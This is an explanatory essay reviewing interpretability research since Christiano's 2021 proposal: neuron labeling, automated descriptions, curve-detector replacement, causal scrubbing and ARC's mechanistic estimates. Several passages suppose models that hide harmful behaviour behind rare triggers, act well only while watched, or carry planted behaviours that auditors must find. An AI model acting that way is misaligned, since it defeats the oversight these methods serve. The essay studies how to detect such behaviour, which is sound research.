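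The choice of test text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that a theory of a model should be able to predict what the model does in unfamiliar situations, and asked for tests on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. This is very important for Christiano's purpose because a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide large errors on rare inputs, and a model planning deliberate harm might reveal it only on such inputs.

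Other researchers questioned how much the work changes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton, who works with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, since labeling a neuron doesn't explain what the network computes with it. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Nanda objected that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

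Work from Anthropic's fellows program partly supports Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John the evangelist, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

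In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers squeeze more features than there are dimensions into the residual stream, the shared set of numbers through which layers pass information to one another. If she is right, researchers could find every neuron readable and still have trouble following the information passed between layers.

### AI systems that do the reading

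Later work has supported Christiano's hope for automation more than any other part of his argument. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Goodfire now uses AI agents that run experiments on a neuron and write a short description of it. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, although the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

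In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones that a language model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could possibly repair. The result is impressive for a short description in English, but it doesn't meet Christiano's standard of no loss in performance. It also depends on a language model to predict the activations, whereas Christiano wanted an algorithm that people fully understand.

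Automated descriptions can already help with safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and their effects on the output. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped auditors find behaviors that researchers had hidden in models, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

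Automating interpretability raises the question of why anyone should trust the model doing the auditing, which Christiano's post doesn't discuss. Olah (2023) raised it in *Interpretability Dreams*, though he thought AI might turn out to be the best way for interpretability to keep up with AI. There may be ways around the problem, but he worried that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. He preferred that people do the analysis if at all possible, perhaps using larger patterns in networks, such as families of related features, to reduce the work. As a compromise, AI could speed up the research while people verified the important parts, but the amount people can check would again limit scale.

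### The condition for changing course

Interpretability work since 2021 hasn't met Christiano's condition for turning to scale. It has become easier, at least for simple behaviors in sparse models and for describing single neurons. Researchers have probably also learned some general lessons, such as that weak activations matter little on ordinary text, but they still disagree about how widely these lessons apply.

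His claim about the bottleneck has also held up fairly well. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of understanding anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker measures. Researchers still don't fully understand one network with only 432 parameters, and the difficulty there can't be due to size.

But the condition is flawed because it takes effect only once researchers understand many small circuits, so it can't be used to test whether deep understanding is too hard to achieve often. After five years, few examples meet the standard Christiano wanted. That should count somewhat against his approach, though it also shows that he identified the right problem.

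## Replacing part of a network with code one understands

Christiano took his standard from an experiment on InceptionV1's curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, they tested both versions on synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the artificial neurons responded much as the natural ones did.

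This didn't show whether the rest of InceptionV1 could use the artificial neurons, so the researchers also ran a preliminary experiment inside the network. According to *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, setting the curve neurons' activations to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and substituting the hand-written version recovered about half of the loss. Christiano thought a fully successful replacement would be much stronger evidence than "anything else that we think we know about neural networks." Code that is wrong in ways that matter reduces the network's accuracy, so it can be tested more strictly than a vague explanation, which can fit almost anything a neuron does.

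The usual way to score such a test is:

recovered share = (replaced − ablated) / (original − ablated)

"Original" is the intact network's performance, "ablated" is its performance with the part switched off, and "replaced" is its performance with the new code in its place. A share of 0 means the code is no better than switching the part off, and a share of 1 means it is as good as the original. The share in the curve experiment was about 0.5.

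### Why half was not enough

The score depends heavily on how much damage the ablation does, so a score of 0.5 need not mean half an understanding. In an invented example, a network scores 80%, and setting a group of neurons to zero lowers this to 40% because the later layers never received all those zeros during training. A crude replacement that outputs typical activation levels, without detecting anything, raises the network's score to 70%. The recovered share is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.75.

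Suppose a network trained from the start without those neurons would have scored 79%. The neurons would then add only one percentage point, and the network with the crude replacement would score nine points lower than one that never had them. Christiano worried about this. The curve ablation did far less damage than the ablation in this example, but he still thought matching the original would be much more informative than doing half as well, and that it was achievable.

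He also thought the sample was small enough that the result could be noise, although he doubted that all of it was. For a sense of scale, if a network is right 75% of the time, a test on 1,000 images measures its accuracy with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. That is almost as large as the improvement in question. (Testing both versions on the same images helps, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison.)

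Curves might also be one of the easiest cases, and replacing a single random neuron could be much harder. But Christiano's main reservation was that the researchers hadn't put much effort into the experiment and could predictably have done better. For example, their version worked in grayscale, while the original used color.

Christiano suggested three changes. He would have allowed the replacement to be any efficient function of the earlier neurons, whereas the researchers had built theirs one weight at a time in the same architecture as the original. He also preferred to go back and forth between studying where the two versions differed and revising the code. Olah had avoided looking at the model while first writing the replacement, to reduce the risk of cheating. Finally, Christiano thought it would be fine to start with a single orientation of curve, even though replacing a smaller part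 has a smaller effect on accuracy, which must be measured more carefully.

The first two changes make a good score easier to reach but weaker as evidence. Someone who keeps patching the code wherever it disagrees with the network may end up with a long list of exceptions that performs perfectly but explains little. The replacement test can't show whether researchers understand the code they have written, and Christiano accepted that they would need a subtler judgment to decide that.

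### The curve detectors since 2021

Christiano recommended "finishing the job" on curve detectors as a first project for someone entering the field, though he worried that it would be hard and that people wouldn't appreciate it enough. Nobody seems to have published a replacement that performs as well as the original.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found curve features at orientations that no single neuron covered. One neuron that responded to curves in two very different directions split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a third that still responded to both directions. The third feature shrank as Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer features at once. The original experiment therefore probably replaced only part of the network's curve detection, and its 3.3% measures the contribution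 of the known curve neurons, not of all curve detection in the network.

Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers, a newer architecture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes features that respond to curves. The researchers tested them on synthetic images with curves of varying angle and curvature. Like Gorton's work, the paper describes when the detectors fire but doesn't replace them with hand-written code.

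### Testing explanations of language models

Writing replacement code by hand is slow. In 2022 the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, a way to test an explanation without writing such code. A researcher states which differences between inputs matter to a part of the network. Suppose the theory is that one part detects only whether a bracket is open. When the network reads a text with an open bracket, the researcher replaces that part's activation with the one it produces on another text with an open bracket. If the theory is right, the network should perform as well as before, however different the two texts are. This is a demanding test of what information the part passes on, but it doesn't require the researcher to specify how the part computes that information.

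Well-known explanations have done poorly on tests like these. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a forum discussion between researchers, considers induction heads, components that help a language model continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". The participants estimated that code doing only this would recover perhaps 10–20% of the performance lost by replacing the head's output with its average, which fit their causal scrubbing results. Their best example was a head in the small version of GPT-2 that discourages the model from copying earlier words. An explanation based on this behavior recovered 77%, but a more specific version recovered only 30–40%.

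Even 77% may be far too low for Christiano's purpose. One participant pointed out that the small GPT-2 already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a model with averaged outputs, because basic grammar accounts for so much of the score. An explanation could therefore score very well and leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more capable, and potentially more dangerous, than GPT-2. The participant roughly estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

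Another participant doubted that researchers need anything close to 99%. The test itself might cause some of the performance loss, because any substitution gives the rest of the network slightly unfamiliar inputs. The first participant saw no reason to assume this, since the explanation might be wrong. Retraining the rest of the network around the replacement could help identify the cause, but the retrained layers might also learn to do what the replacement left out.

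Researchers can run a similar test on a whole layer with a sparse autoencoder. They pass its reconstruction of the layer's activations to the later layers in place of the originals and measure how much the loss rises. A small rise means the features preserve most of what the network uses, though a person may still not understand them.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao proposes a stricter version in which researchers predict each feature's activations from its explanation, then substitute the predictions for the real activations. Goodfire's test of its neuron descriptions worked roughly like this. For circuits, Gao would like to use causal scrubbing or something better. His team's sparse circuits passed a weaker test, in which the researchers fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value over all the training text. Earlier work had often averaged only over examples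 of the task, which is more lenient because an average over Python code with an open quotation mark can still give the network the information that its input is Python.

Every technique still scores zero on the strictest tests, so those tests can't show which of two methods is better. Gao therefore wants researchers to keep tightening the tests that some methods can pass. He sees an incentive problem, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may do much more work for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. He proposes that the field value rigor more.

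### When a better network explains nothing

All of these tests rest on the assumption that matching the network's performance is good evidence of understanding it. In January 2026, Christiano's organization, ARC, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. It contains a case where that assumption fails. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers and pick out the position of the second largest.

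For two numbers, ARC built a perfect network by hand. It has two neurons, both starting at zero. The first adds each new number and the second subtracts it. At each step, each neuron also subtracts its own previous value and adds the other's, and any negative result becomes zero. On the inputs 3 and 1:

- After reading 3, the neurons hold max(0, 3) = 3 and max(0, −3) = 0.
- After reading 1, they hold max(0, −3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and max(0, 3 − 0 − 1) = 2.
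- The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, 0 − 2 = −2. The score for the second position is the reverse, 2 − 0 = 2.

The network picks the second position, which is correct because 1 is the smaller number. In general, the first neuron holds how much larger the second number is than the first, and the second neuron holds how much smaller it is. One of these amounts is always zero, so the network gets every pair right unless the numbers are equal.

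ARC compared hand-built networks like this one with trained networks of three sizes:

| Parameters in trained network | Numbers in sequence | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy | Does ARC understand the trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Only in part |

ARC could describe a few neurons in the 432-parameter network. One holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that. Others compute the maximum with one particular number left out, which is useful for this task. For the sequence 5, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9. Only leaving out the second number lowers the maximum, which shows that the largest number is in the second position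 and that the second largest is 7.

ARC's researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that scores 99%. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and most of them don't correspond to anything in the hand-built one. The researchers could describe five of the 16, but most of the remaining 11 have denser connections. The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of sequences and the hand-built one on only 1%, so the two must disagree on at least 3.7%. An explanation of the trained network would have to account for its extra mistakes.

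The hand-built network scores above 1 on the formula for recovered share. Christiano had hoped that recovering more than 100% of the performance would give researchers confidence that they understood the most important things a model was doing. That inference is much safer when the code replaces only part of a network, because later layers have adapted to the original part's outputs, including their scale and some of their quirks. A new curve detector has to produce something those layers can use. A substitute for a whole network only has to give good answers, and it can get them in a completely different way.

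Even if the new part works with the rest of the network, it may behave differently from the old one on rare inputs. If the original misbehaves only on a trigger that appears once in a billion inputs, code that never misbehaves would pass the replacement test on ordinary data, and the researchers might conclude that the original never misbehaves either.

### Explaining a network's accuracy from its weights

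ARC therefore uses a different standard. It asks researchers for a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights instead of from running it on samples. For the 10-parameter network, ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the numbers using coefficients that are equal to within about 1 part in 2,000, so it errs only when the numbers are nearly the same. The predicted error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

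ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Someone relying on sampling concludes that it nearly always outputs 1. Someone making a mechanistic estimate can count those hundred cases but can't assume anything about other inputs without a reason based on the network's structure. This caution is appropriate given Christiano's worry about models that behave well only while people are watching.

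One can also use structure to identify events too rare to find by sampling. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that directly by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but a few million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

To judge whether an estimate amounts to full understanding, ARC uses surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) sets out:

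total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. The first term counts the things that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the result still is given the explanation. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, so with no explanation the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit to the first term but lowers the total to about 107. The full explanation is that the circuit's bottom half is the exact negation of its top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Checking that the gates match up this way adds 23 bits to the first term and reduces the second to zero.

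ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the optimization that went into selecting it, with both measured in bits. Its explanation of the 10-parameter network takes about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly about right. The same case-by-case method would fail on a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially and the explanation would soon need more bits than the weights contain. ARC's 99% network shows that a small network can do the task, but it leaves the trained 432-parameter network's 95.3% almost as surprising as before.

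This standard is stricter than Christiano's in one way, but looser in that it doesn't require people to understand the explanation. Christiano wanted algorithms that people fully understand, while ARC now expects that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use the explanation to produce the estimate. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'."

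### Progress on mechanistic estimates

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. This is an easier goal than full understanding, but ARC would regard success on most of its larger networks as a major breakthrough. Readers who took up the challenge have described more of the network. One found that four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Nobody seems to have turned such descriptions into an estimate that meets the challenge.

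ARC has done better with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which has Christiano as a senior author, studies simple layered networks with random weights. Its method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of activations at each layer in turn. It tracks averages, then how pairs of neurons vary together, then more complicated relationships if there is enough compute. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across a wide range of compute levels, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

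The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times too small for that many samples to detect, with a typical error under 30%. It works less well on deeper networks, and at eight layers its most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers haven't optimized their code.

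Trained networks are the main difficulty, because the method assumes that activations stay close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, and training can create intricate structure that breaks this assumption. ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms by updating an explanation alongside the weights at every step of training. Its public contest with AIcrowd, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, offers at least $100,000 in prizes, but it too concerns random networks, not the 432-parameter one.

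In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano notes that nobody can analyze how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it solves randomly generated math problems, though anyone can measure the rate. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity, admits that the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag."
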